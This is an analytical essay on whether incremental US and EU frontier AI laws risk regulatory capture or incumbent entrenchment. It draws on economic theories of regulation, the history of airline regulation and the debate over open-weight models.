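# Regulatory capture and incumbent entrenchment as objections to incremental frontier AI regulation

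## What the objection claims and how it could be tested

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law that applies to companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are usually called frontier developers. Most of this law so far is incremental. Legislatures gradually add duties, such as publishing information, testing models and admitting auditors, while the companies keep building more capable models. The alternatives are a ban, a pause in development, or no regulation.

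Critics of incremental regulation often object that the leading AI companies will end up writing the rules meant to constrain them, a problem they call regulatory capture. These critics come from two groups that agree on little else. Open-source advocates fear rules strict enough to shut out smaller rivals and freely published models, while advocates of a pause fear rules so weak that they amount to official permission to carry on.

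### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, is a disclosure law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each company decides what its framework says about a list of required topics, and is then legally bound to follow it. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, but the law doesn't require those assessments to reach any particular result.

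The best-known example of a testing requirement is SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53. It would have required companies to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train, as Brice reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024).

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, as the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the statute and whether its internal controls work, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, forbids the developer and auditor to hold a financial interest in each other or to make payment depend on the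 findings, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

Which companies owe these duties depends mostly on a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, and count later fine-tuning along with the original training run. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. A smaller company above the compute threshold owes mainly a short transparency report and reports of serious incidents.

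A compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and outsiders may be able to check it. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists both considerations for a yearly review of its definitions. But compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones, or more so. A fixed threshold could also cover many more models over time unless it is raised. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm briefing, reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

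Five laws come up again and again in the dispute.

| Law | Year | Status | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | In force; duties on general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the riskiest (presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP) |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training cost |
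| California SB 53 | 2025 | In effect since January 1, 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025, final text 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same thresholds as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Same thresholds as SB 53 |

The New York entry lists two years because Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, the final version on March 27, 2026. The compute figure for SB 1047 comes from Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill would also have covered some projects that spent $10 million or more modifying an existing model.

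None of the five is a licensing law, which would require a developer to get government permission before it trains or releases a model. Licensing is the textbook case of a rule that keeps newcomers out. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does bar large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the supervising office's costs. But the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contact persons, and the developer does not need approval for the model to file it.

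Preemption, in which a federal rule displaces state law on the same subject, is a separate matter. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not by itself displace state laws, and Illinois still legislated seven months later. The effect of preemption on the industry would depend on what replaces the state laws, since either a demanding federal standard or a nearly empty one could preempt them.

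A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, so anyone can run and modify the model. The developer cannot recall the copies afterwards or watch what people do with them. A legal duty that depends on continuing control over a model is therefore much harder for an open-weight developer to meet than for a company that sells access through its own servers.

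### Capture and entrenchment

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The influence can come through lobbying, donations, jobs for former officials, research funding or control of information. The bad outcome can lie in the content of a rule, its enforcement, or the design of the agency behind it. People often use the term more loosely, for any law that a large company likes.

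Capture requires both conditions. Suppose that a developer's engineers show legislative staff that a draft definition of "safety incident" would miss the theft of model weights, and the staff correct it. The company has influenced the law, but this isn't capture because the public is better off. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation desirable, since regulators often lack technical knowledge. Now suppose that a legislature copies its compute threshold from another state without hearing from any company, and the threshold fails to cover a dangerous model trained with less computation. The model's developer benefits from this policy failure, but it isn't capture either, because the developer did nothing to obtain the rule.

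The veto of SB 1047 shows how hard it can be to establish both conditions in a real case. Brice describes an intense industry lobbying campaign against the bill, but how much the lobbying contributed to the veto is uncertain. Newsom gave his own reasons, including that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, and the fact that the veto followed the lobbying doesn't settle the question. Whether the veto harmed the public is also disputed, because some people think the bill would have averted disasters and others think it would have crushed small developers.

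No one can apply the first condition neutrally. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, and a rule that serves one goal may set back another. Anyone who alleges capture therefore relies on a view of what good policy would have been, and it helps when they state it.

Incumbent entrenchment is a different charge from capture and is easier to prove. It means a lasting advantage for established firms over entrants, whether or not anyone sought it. A well-meant reporting rule with high fixed costs could entrench the largest developers even if all of them had opposed it. Capture can also occur without entrenchment. For example, if industry lobbying removes the substantive requirements from a safety law, new start-ups escape them as well as large firms. Evidence that a law favors large companies is evidence of entrenchment, but proving capture also requires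 some evidence of how the law came about and why the result is bad for the public.

### Two objections under one name

The better-known objection concerns barrier-raising capture, in which incumbents obtain strict rules that rivals find harder to meet. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, and Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI governance who mention capture mean his model. Open-source developers, investors in young companies and scholars wary of regulation make this argument. They fear a market in which only a few closed developers can afford the lawyers, testers and auditors that the law requires. They recommend fewer rules on models, or rules of another kind. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, counts capture among the problems of a central AI regulator and proposes private governance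 instead. It also points out that capture need not involve corruption.

Pause advocates, who want governments to halt the training of more capable models, worry about rule-weakening capture, in which industry obtains weak rules, exemptions or no rules at all. Political scientists sometimes call this "corrosive capture". On this view, a disclosure law is worse than it looks, because companies publish their frameworks, officials file them, and the public concludes that somebody is in charge while the companies keep racing to build more capable models. Pause advocates see a halt as the remedy because they expect the same lobbyists to influence any further small steps.

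One general argument supports both camps equally well. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation tends over time to reflect the preferences of concentrated industry groups, because they have more resources and more at stake than a diffuse public. It argues that this tendency is stronger in AI because innovation is fast, resources are concentrated and the industry is better informed. If all of that is true, the industry will tend to get what it wants, but that could be either strict rules or weak ones. To find out which, one has to look at how the companies behave.

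The two objections imply opposite behavior by leading developers. If the danger is barrier-raising capture, they would ask for demanding rules, resist exemptions for small or open-weight developers, and welcome licensing. Under rule-weakening capture, they would fight binding duties, press for higher thresholds and narrower definitions, and endorse a bill only after its strongest provisions were removed. A letter from a leading developer asking a legislature to delete a testing requirement therefore supports the pause advocates and counts against the open-source camp, so it cannot be used as proof of "capture" in general.

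The opposition is less clear-cut than this suggests. One developer may back a strict bill while another pays to defeat it, and a single rule can be too weak for one purpose and too strict for another. In its findings, the California Legislature notes that the major developers had voluntarily adopted frontier AI frameworks before SB 53 made them compulsory. Turning existing practice into law costs little for the companies that already follow it. A pause advocate will conclude that the law changes nothing, and an open-source advocate will conclude that it forces latecomers to copy the leaders. Both could be right about the same clause, though the $500 million revenue test considerably weakens the second complaint.

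### Three questions for the evidence

To show capture in a particular law one needs answers to three questions.

The best evidence of what the firms asked for is the letters, proposed amendments and position papers they sent to legislators and regulators, along with records of meetings. Public statements are a poor substitute, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The same question applies to developers that endorse a bill, developers that campaign against it, and those who accuse others of capture. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, including statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Clément Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Both are part of the industry whose influence is at issue and have a commercial interest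 in light rules for open models, though this does not make them wrong.

Comparing a bill's drafts can show whether its text moved toward what companies requested. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists changes that narrowed SB 53. One removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered and instead required a yearly report with recommendations to the legislature. Another excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The first change makes the law harder to tighten later and the second spares smaller developers, so they bear differently on the capture and entrenchment objections. Neither change shows who wanted it. A change is evidence of influence only when it matches a documented request, and even then legislators may have had their own reasons.

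Most of the disagreement is over who gained compared with the likely alternative, and the answer depends on which alternative is used as the baseline. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. Compared with SB 1047, SB 53 looks like a win for the developers. But the governor had already vetoed SB 1047. If the realistic alternative in 2025 was no Californian law at all, SB 53 placed duties on large developers that they would otherwise have escaped. Pause advocates tend to compare each law with a halt, and open-source advocates with an unregulated market. Either comparison is a legitimate way to express a preference, but a test of capture needs a baseline that might have happened without the industry's influence, and anyone alleging capture needs to give some reason to think it would have.

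## Economic theory: when an industry gains from being regulated

Judging whether an industry influenced a law requires some idea of what the industry would have wanted. For most of the twentieth century, economists gave this little attention and generally assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures such as monopoly and pollution. Stigler (1971) instead explained regulation in terms of supply and demand. Industries want the government to use its powers in their favor, and the political process lets fairly small groups obtain such favors.

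### Small groups with large stakes

The state's most important power here is coercion, which no private firm has. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* lists four ways a business may want the state to use it: to pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (or help complementary ones), and fix prices. Firms usually prefer entry barriers to subsidies, because newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy. Entry barriers can also be inconspicuous. For example, a grandfather clause exempts existing firms from a new requirement, which makes entry relatively more expensive without mentioning competition.

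To explain why a democracy would supply such rules, Stigler borrowed from the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose that each year a rule costs ten million customers $2 each and adds $5 million to the profits of each of four companies. Hardly any customer will study a bill to save $2, but each company can hire a lobbyist and still gain millions. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so Olson's argument fits it well. Some of the losers are even harder to organize than customers. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors private governance of AI, points out that they include entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market.

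Stigler's most famous claim is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The sentence before it, which Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018) reproduces, allows that regulation may also be "thrust upon" an industry. His evidence was fairly thin. He found, for example, that American states set stricter limits on truck weights where railroads made shorter hauls and so competed more directly with trucks. But Carrigan and Coglianese note that a legislature concerned only with safety might have set the same limits, because sparsely populated states have longer hauls and heavy trucks on their roads endanger fewer people.

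Speaking of "the industry" can also hide disagreements between companies. *Law Proofing the Future*, for example, treats "Big Tech" as a single bloc. In the essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Cary Coglianese objects that Stigler treated businesses as a single actor even though they often fight each other over regulation. In AI, a company that sells access to a closed model and a company that publishes its weights may want opposite things from the same bill.

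### Regulators also answer to voters

Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist, published the standard correction to Stigler's theory in 1976. In his model, a regulator seeks support from consumers as well as from the industry. Each time the regulator raises the price, it gains support from the industry, whose profits grow, and loses support from consumers. It stops when the next increase would lose as much support as it gains. At the price a monopolist would choose, a further small increase adds nothing to profit but still annoys consumers, so the regulator stops below that price and the industry gets only part of what it wants.

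The same reasoning applies to a legislator deciding how strict an AI law should be. If both voters and developers matter to the legislator, the final law will usually fall between what each group would choose. A bill that moves halfway toward the developers' requests is weak evidence of capture, because ordinary political bargaining would also produce it.

In a later essay for Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman draws a distinction that Stigler's article lacks, between creating a regulatory system and operating it. Industries often resist new regulation, as they did with the consumer laws of the Progressive Era and the labor laws of the New Deal, but they usually play a prominent part in running the system once it exists. If AI follows this pattern, we can learn little from a developer's campaign against a bill about how much influence the developer will have over the agency that enforces it.

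He also describes how even a well-organized lobby can lose once the system it defends becomes too expensive for everyone else. In 1971 Peltzman worked on a White House plan to let truckers and railroads compete more freely. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, had the plan killed because truckers and their union had frightened members in most districts. Ford revived it as president a few years later, when inflation had made falling freight prices politically valuable and railroad failures were costing the government billions. Congress went on to enact the reforms.

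### The airlines: forty years without a new national carrier

American airline regulation between 1938 and 1978 fits Stigler's theory unusually well. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created a federal agency, later called the Civil Aeronautics Board, that controlled fares and decided who could fly each route. Levine (1976), in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, writes that Congress passed the law largely at the industry's request, to protect existing carriers from newcomers. A grandfather clause let sixteen national airlines, known as trunk carriers, keep the routes they already flew.

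Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, confirm the frequent claim by critics of regulation that the Board never admitted a new trunk carrier. But the Board did admit "local service" airlines during and after the Second World War to fly to smaller communities. It kept them mostly off the trunk routes, and in 1978 they still accounted for less than 10 percent of domestic passenger miles. Mergers reduced the sixteen trunk carriers to eleven by the late 1970s (Levine counts ten), even though traffic had grown by 14 to 16 percent a year since 1938, or more than a hundredfold in total.

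Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that regulation raised domestic airfares by as much as 50 to 100 percent. The airlines had asked for the system and the public was worse off, so both conditions for capture appear to hold. However, Depression-era policymakers had their own reasons for wanting it. Borenstein and Rose note that they feared "destructive competition" and wanted a strong airline industry for national defense.

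The protected airlines did not become very profitable. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Board in 1977 and 1978, reports that the trunk carriers earned only about 3 percent on equity in the first half of the 1970s (Kahn, in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?*). According to Levine, efficient airlines could not attract passengers with lower fares, so they offered more frequent flights and more spacious seating. Less efficient airlines had to match them, which raised their costs, and the Board then raised fares to restore their profits. The higher fares let the efficient airlines afford still more flights, which restarted the cycle. Unionized employees, especially pilots, took part of the gains as higher wages. Regulation can therefore entrench incumbents at the public's expense without making their shareholders rich, so low profits don't disprove capture.

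The airline case is good evidence about what a licensing system for AI might do over several decades, but much weaker evidence about a duty to publish a safety framework. An airline needed permission for each new route and could charge only fares that the Board accepted, while the state AI laws impose neither kind of control.

### Raising rivals' costs

A rule can help an incumbent without explicitly barring competitors. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it burdens its rivals more. If rivals then charge more or produce less, the firm can raise its own price, and it gains when the price rises by more than its own cost per unit. Unlike selling below cost to ruin a competitor, this strategy doesn't require a long period of losses first. Filippo Lancieri and Luigi Zingales give the example of Hewlett Packard, which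 pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs.

Rules that favor large firms may still benefit the public on balance. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two American examples: the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Both impose administrative costs that large firms can handle far better than small ones.

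Suppose an AI safety law costs every developer it covers $20 million a year, regardless of size, and each company initially keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit. All figures in this example are invented.

| Invented company | Annual revenue | Profit before the law | Compliance cost | Cost as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $10 billion | $1 billion | $20 million | 0.2% |
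| Mid-sized rival | $600 million | $60 million | $20 million | 3.3% |
| Small developer | $100 million | $10 million | $20 million | 20% |

First, let the law cover everyone, and consider only the large and the small developer. The small one goes from a profit of $10 million to a loss of $10 million and eventually closes. The large one pays $20 million but can now compete for customers who used to spend $100 million a year elsewhere. It gains overall if

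(s × m × R) + (p × L) > F

where F is the compliance cost, R is the small developer's former revenue, s is the share of it that the large developer wins, and m is the profit on each additional dollar of sales. L is the large developer's own revenue, and p is the percentage by which it can raise prices without losing customers. The margin m is probably well above 10 percent, because foundation models cost a great deal to train and little to run for one more customer, as Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, observe. If m is 40 percent and prices don't change, the large developer breaks even by winning half of the small one's business. Alternatively, it can win no new customers at all and break even by raising its prices 0.2 percent.

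The result changes when several large developers share the market. Suppose there are five, and each pays $20 million. Even if they win all of the small developer's customers, together they gain $40 million but spend $100 million. They profit from the law only if it removes many small competitors or lets prices rise. Large developers in a competitive market therefore have less to gain from such a law than a single dominant firm does.

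If the same law exempts companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less, the small developer pays nothing and stays in business. The large developer still pays $20 million and gets nothing for it, since its rival's costs haven't changed. On these numbers, a profit-seeking large developer would oppose the law or ask the legislature to remove the exemption.

In the final case, the threshold stays in place and the large developer has a rival with $600 million in revenue. The rival's profit falls by a third, from $60 million to $40 million, but it survives. A fixed annual cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve another customer, so the rival has no immediate reason to raise its prices. The large developer benefits only if the rival responds in a slower way, such as by cutting research or selling itself to a bigger company.

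The threshold also discourages growth. A company with exactly $500 million in revenue earns $50 million and has no compliance costs. Just above that line, its profit drops to about $30 million, and it needs $700 million in revenue to earn $50 million again. A start-up approaching the threshold might delay its expansion or give up some independence to a larger partner. A rule that exempts the smallest companies can therefore still protect the largest ones from their strongest challengers. Lighter duties just above the threshold, or costs that rise with revenue, would reduce the problem.

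A threshold based only on training compute can also move a market from the second case toward the first. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that as more models cross a fixed threshold, the law will apply to smaller firms that may be unable to comply. It recommends regulating the largest AI companies rather than models above a certain size. The state laws partly do this by adding a revenue test.

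### Bootleggers and Baptists

Few companies openly ask legislatures to protect them from competition. The economist Bruce Yandle argued in 1983 that lasting regulation often has two kinds of supporters, whom he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought the sales were wrong, while bootleggers liked the bans because they closed legal sellers for the day. The bootleggers could profit without defending the bans publicly because the Baptists supplied a respectable argument for them.

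The R Street Institute applies this model to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers, who can support costly rules while appearing to share the advocates' concern. It accepts that many advocates, and perhaps some companies, are sincere, but argues that the outcome is the same as if industry had lobbied for the rules directly. As evidence that the developers have a motive, it cites intense competition. It says that technical leadership has alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80 percent since 2023.

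That argument about incentives is reasonable, but R Street doesn't identify a clause that a developer obtained through such an alliance. Vipra and Korinek also worry about regulatory capture, but they describe nearly the opposite market. They see a strong tendency toward concentration in the most advanced models, which could give a few producers the power to influence regulators and a reason to lobby against new entrants. If fierce and weak competition both lead to a prediction of capture, we can't tell from the state of the market whether capture has happened.

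Yandle's model also leaves open whether the Baptists are right. If an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, a testing requirement may be good policy even though it pleases a large company. The same kind of alliance can form against regulation. An academic who values open science and an investor who wants light rules for a portfolio company may oppose the same bill, and the investor's interest doesn't make the academic's argument wrong.

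### Weak rules, and what counts as proof

The models so far mostly explain why a firm might want strict rules. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, drew attention to capture that weakens rules. In his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, Carpenter describes one form, in which lawmakers intend a rule to serve the public but a captured agency weakens it when interpreting or applying it. This is close to what pause advocates fear from AI disclosure laws. In the same collection, the finance scholar Anat Admati argues that capture can also produce rules that are both inadequate and overly complex. Such a law would burden small companies without restraining large ones.

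Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture. An accuser has to state what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could contradict, and show that policy moved away from that position toward the industry's. The accuser also has to show that the industry deliberately acted to bring about the change, and that its actions explain a good part of it. The first step is easy for tobacco, because the health evidence is overwhelming, but hard for frontier AI, because experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

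Carpenter also shows mathematically how a neutral regulator can end up favoring established firms. Because the regulator has more data on older firms, it is less uncertain about their new products and reasonably approves them more readily. He and his colleagues found that this explanation fits the behavior of the US Food and Drug Administration much better than Stigler's does. Something similar could happen in AI if an agency reviews several models from one company before it reviews any from another.

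Carpenter also points out that the drug companies that stood to gain most from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both of them hard. So even if an AI developer lobbies against a law, the law may still entrench it. Companies may misjudge their long-term interest, or they may care more about immediate costs and loss of control than about a future advantage over rivals.

### Where the models give no answer

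These models explain little about rules that apply only to the largest firms. Stigler's incumbents want burdens that fall on newcomers, and Salop and Scheffman's dominant firm wants burdens that weigh more heavily on its rivals. A law with a $500 million revenue threshold places neither kind of burden on a small start-up. If a large developer supports such a law anyway, it may have other motives, and the models give no way to tell which. It may hope to avoid a stricter law, as R Street suggests some firms do. It may already do what the law requires and want its large competitors to bear the same cost. Its leaders may also believe that the risks are serious.

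A model of fixed compliance costs also doesn't easily explain why a large developer would lobby hard. In the invented example, $20 million is less than the large developer's average daily revenue, and a company of that size would be unlikely to fight a long campaign over paperwork. If it lobbies hard, it is more likely to be worried about delayed releases, legal liability, or a precedent for stricter rules, none of which the model includes.

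Open-weight developers pose a different problem, because no amount of spending would let them meet a duty that depends on controlling published copies. The economic models also measure harm to the public mainly through prices and choice. Vipra and Korinek note that producers in a concentrated market might take more care over safety, since they would feel less pressure to release products quickly. If so, entrenchment could have a benefit that is not captured in a theory based on airlines and trucking.

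The table below shows what each model implies about lobbying on AI. These are inferences, since all the models predate the current laws and most came from other industries. A large company that publishes model weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, belongs in two columns and may have conflicting interests. Exemptions for small developers are the most useful comparison, because a company that simply wants weak rules has little reason to oppose such exemptions and may ask for a similar one itself.

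| Model | Large closed developers | Start-ups | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigler and Olson: organized industries obtain protection | Licensing, or new duties with a grandfather clause for existing firms | No entry controls, though they are harder to organize | No licensing of model releases |
| Peltzman: regulators balance industry against voters | Moderate protection that voters will tolerate, then influence over enforcement | Exemptions presented as help for small business | Exemptions presented as support for research and competition |
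| Salop and Scheffman: raising rivals' costs | Fixed-cost duties that also cover smaller rivals | High revenue thresholds | No duties that depend on controlling published copies |
| Yandle: bootleggers and Baptists | Strict rules, supported alongside safety advocates | Light rules, supported alongside defenders of competition | Light rules, supported alongside defenders of open science |
| Carpenter and Moss: rule-weakening capture | Narrow definitions, voluntary standards and weak enforcement | The same, or no law | The same, or a full exemption |

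## The open-source case: safety rules that only large closed developers can meet

In 2023, the head of a leading closed developer asked Congress to license his own industry. Open-source advocates then began to complain that open-source developers could not meet some proposed safety rules, however much they spent.

### Two proposals from 2023

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, in answer to a question from Senator John Kennedy, that he would "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported. The agency could also revoke licenses. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* called this a smart maneuver, since a company that expects regulation can help shape it by welcoming it.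 In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman said that OpenAI sells its best models as a service partly to protect its intellectual property, and shares their weights only with Microsoft. A rule against publishing weights would therefore have required little change from OpenAI.

By early July, 24 researchers had published a fuller plan. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, reports to regulators and some means of enforcement, which might include a license to deploy a frontier model and perhaps another to develop one. Four of the 24 listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft. The researchers thought licensing was justified only where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and that it might be excessive for the models of the time.

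Anderljung and colleagues also anticipated this objection, listing regulatory capture and the centralization of power among the ways their plan could go wrong. They suggest cooling-off periods for officials who leave to join the industry, rotating posts, independent expertise and subsidies for small developers. These are sensible answers to lobbying and cost, but they don't help a developer when the problem is open release itself. They describe open release as potentially an important public good, but favor caution and suggest holding back dangerous capabilities until safe deployment is "demonstrably feasible".

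### Howard's reply

The paper's acknowledgements list Jeremy Howard, of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, among those who gave feedback. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had already argued in May, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that the greatest risks from a technology come from the people who control it. In July, Howard (2023) developed this argument into a detailed case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*.

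Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that its users will never do harm with it. He argues that a law demanding such a guarantee would force a developer to keep the model on its own servers and offer the public a restricted service. The company's staff could still study and modify the full model and use it to build a better one, so their lead would grow. Outsiders who wanted the same power would have to train their own model, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million, or get hold of an existing one through theft, bribery or blackmail. He adds that a licensing board with the final say over who may build such models could become the most powerful group in the world.

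Howard argues that strict rules are a mistake whether or not AI progress levels off. If it does, the rules were unnecessary, and some capture of a fairly valuable industry is regrettable but tolerable. If AI instead becomes the most powerful technology in history, confining it to a few companies would be a disaster. He concludes that lawmakers should regulate how people use models and leave development alone. He would rely on liability for misuse, and on disclosure and safety checks when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. *Law Proofing the Future* offers a similar remedy on different grounds, arguing that the ordinary law of torts, contracts and fraud is already general enough to handle new technologies.

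If AI becomes that powerful, giving everyone the full model could also be a disaster, because a few malicious users might do more damage than everyone else could prevent. Howard answers that most people are not malicious and will use their models to protect each other. That may be right, but the rest of the argument depends on the empirical assumption that defenders can stop enough attacks. Liability doesn't solve this problem either, because it works badly against someone who cannot pay for the damage or does not expect to survive it.

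Howard mentions the paper's ties to the big developers, but his argument would work even if everyone involved were sincere. Other critics focus on motive. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Both men signed an open letter, organized by Mozilla, arguing that public access and scrutiny make AI safer. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face compared a license to train models to a license to write code. Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz cast AI executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers in Yandle's story.

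### The argument in steps

Put together, these statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Complying with a safety law has a large fixed cost, which weighs most on small developers.
2. A developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor, control or recall the copies.
3. Duties to supervise users, shut a model down or answer for modified versions therefore fall hardest on open-weight developers.
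4. The large closed developers know this, and they advise the people who write the rules.

Critics conclude that safety laws will tend to set requirements that closed incumbents can meet and open rivals cannot. The premises about cost and control would, if true, establish entrenchment. Establishing capture also requires the premise about advice and another that critics often leave out, that the public loses more from restricting open models than it gains in safety.

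### How far thresholds answer the complaint about cost

The revenue test in the state laws spares small developers whether or not they publish their weights, which resolves most of the complaint about cost. An open-weight developer the size of Meta can afford lawyers and auditors as easily as its closed rivals can.

Compute thresholds are less reliable. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as one possible threshold, partly because anyone who can pay for that much computation can probably pay for compliance too. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. A threshold meant to cover dangerous models should therefore fall over time, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested a possible formula for lowering it. But the threshold should rise as computation gets cheaper if it is meant to exempt small developers. A single threshold can't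 serve both purposes, which is a good reason to add a revenue test.

Anderljung and colleagues also noticed a further difficulty with open release. One developer can publish a model trained just below the threshold, and another can train it further until the total exceeds the threshold. Regulators then have to decide who is responsible for the resulting model. Choosing the original publisher makes it responsible for other people's work, while choosing the second developer may impose duties on a small company because of computation that somebody else paid for.

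### What a publisher of weights cannot do

The claim about control is true, as Meta discovered early. In February 2023 it announced the language model LLaMA and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms.

How much this matters depends on what a law requires. The table shows how some of the standards that *Frontier AI Regulation* proposes would apply to the two kinds of developer.

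| Proposed duty | Developer that sells access | Developer that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | Can comply | Can comply, but must assume that some users will strip out the safeguards |
| Admit outside testers before release | Can comply | Can comply |
| Check customers' identities | Can comply | Can check direct recipients only |
| Restrict fine-tuning | Can comply | Can forbid it in a license but cannot prevent it |
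| Tighten safeguards when new risks appear | Can comply | Can publish a new version but cannot change existing copies |
| Withdraw the model at short notice | Can comply | Cannot comply |

An open-weight developer can meet most legal duties that apply before release but very few that apply afterwards. The state laws enacted so far rely little on control after release, so the open-source complaint has less force against them than against the 2023 proposals or the shutdown duty in SB 1047. Howard also feared that the EU AI Act would effectively ban open-source foundation models, but the final Act exempts them from some duties, after a dispute that IEEE Spectrum described as one of the most hotly contested in the negotiations.

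A rule's wording also affects which companies it covers. Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes releasing a model (giving its weights and code to someone else) from deploying it (putting it to use inside or outside the company). OpenAI deploys its models to the public but has released few important language models in years. A rule triggered by release would hardly affect OpenAI, while one triggered by deployment would cover its products but not the publication of weights by itself. A legislature that uses the two words interchangeably could regulate different companies from the ones it intended.

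### Do the closed developers want these rules?

The most prominent accusation of capture came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's lead adviser on AI. On October 14, 2025, he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, about his fear of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

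In Anthropic's full answer a week later, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that Anthropic had supported SB 53's revenue exemption and proposed an early version of it. He added that start-ups are among the company's most important customers and that it would have preferred a single federal standard.

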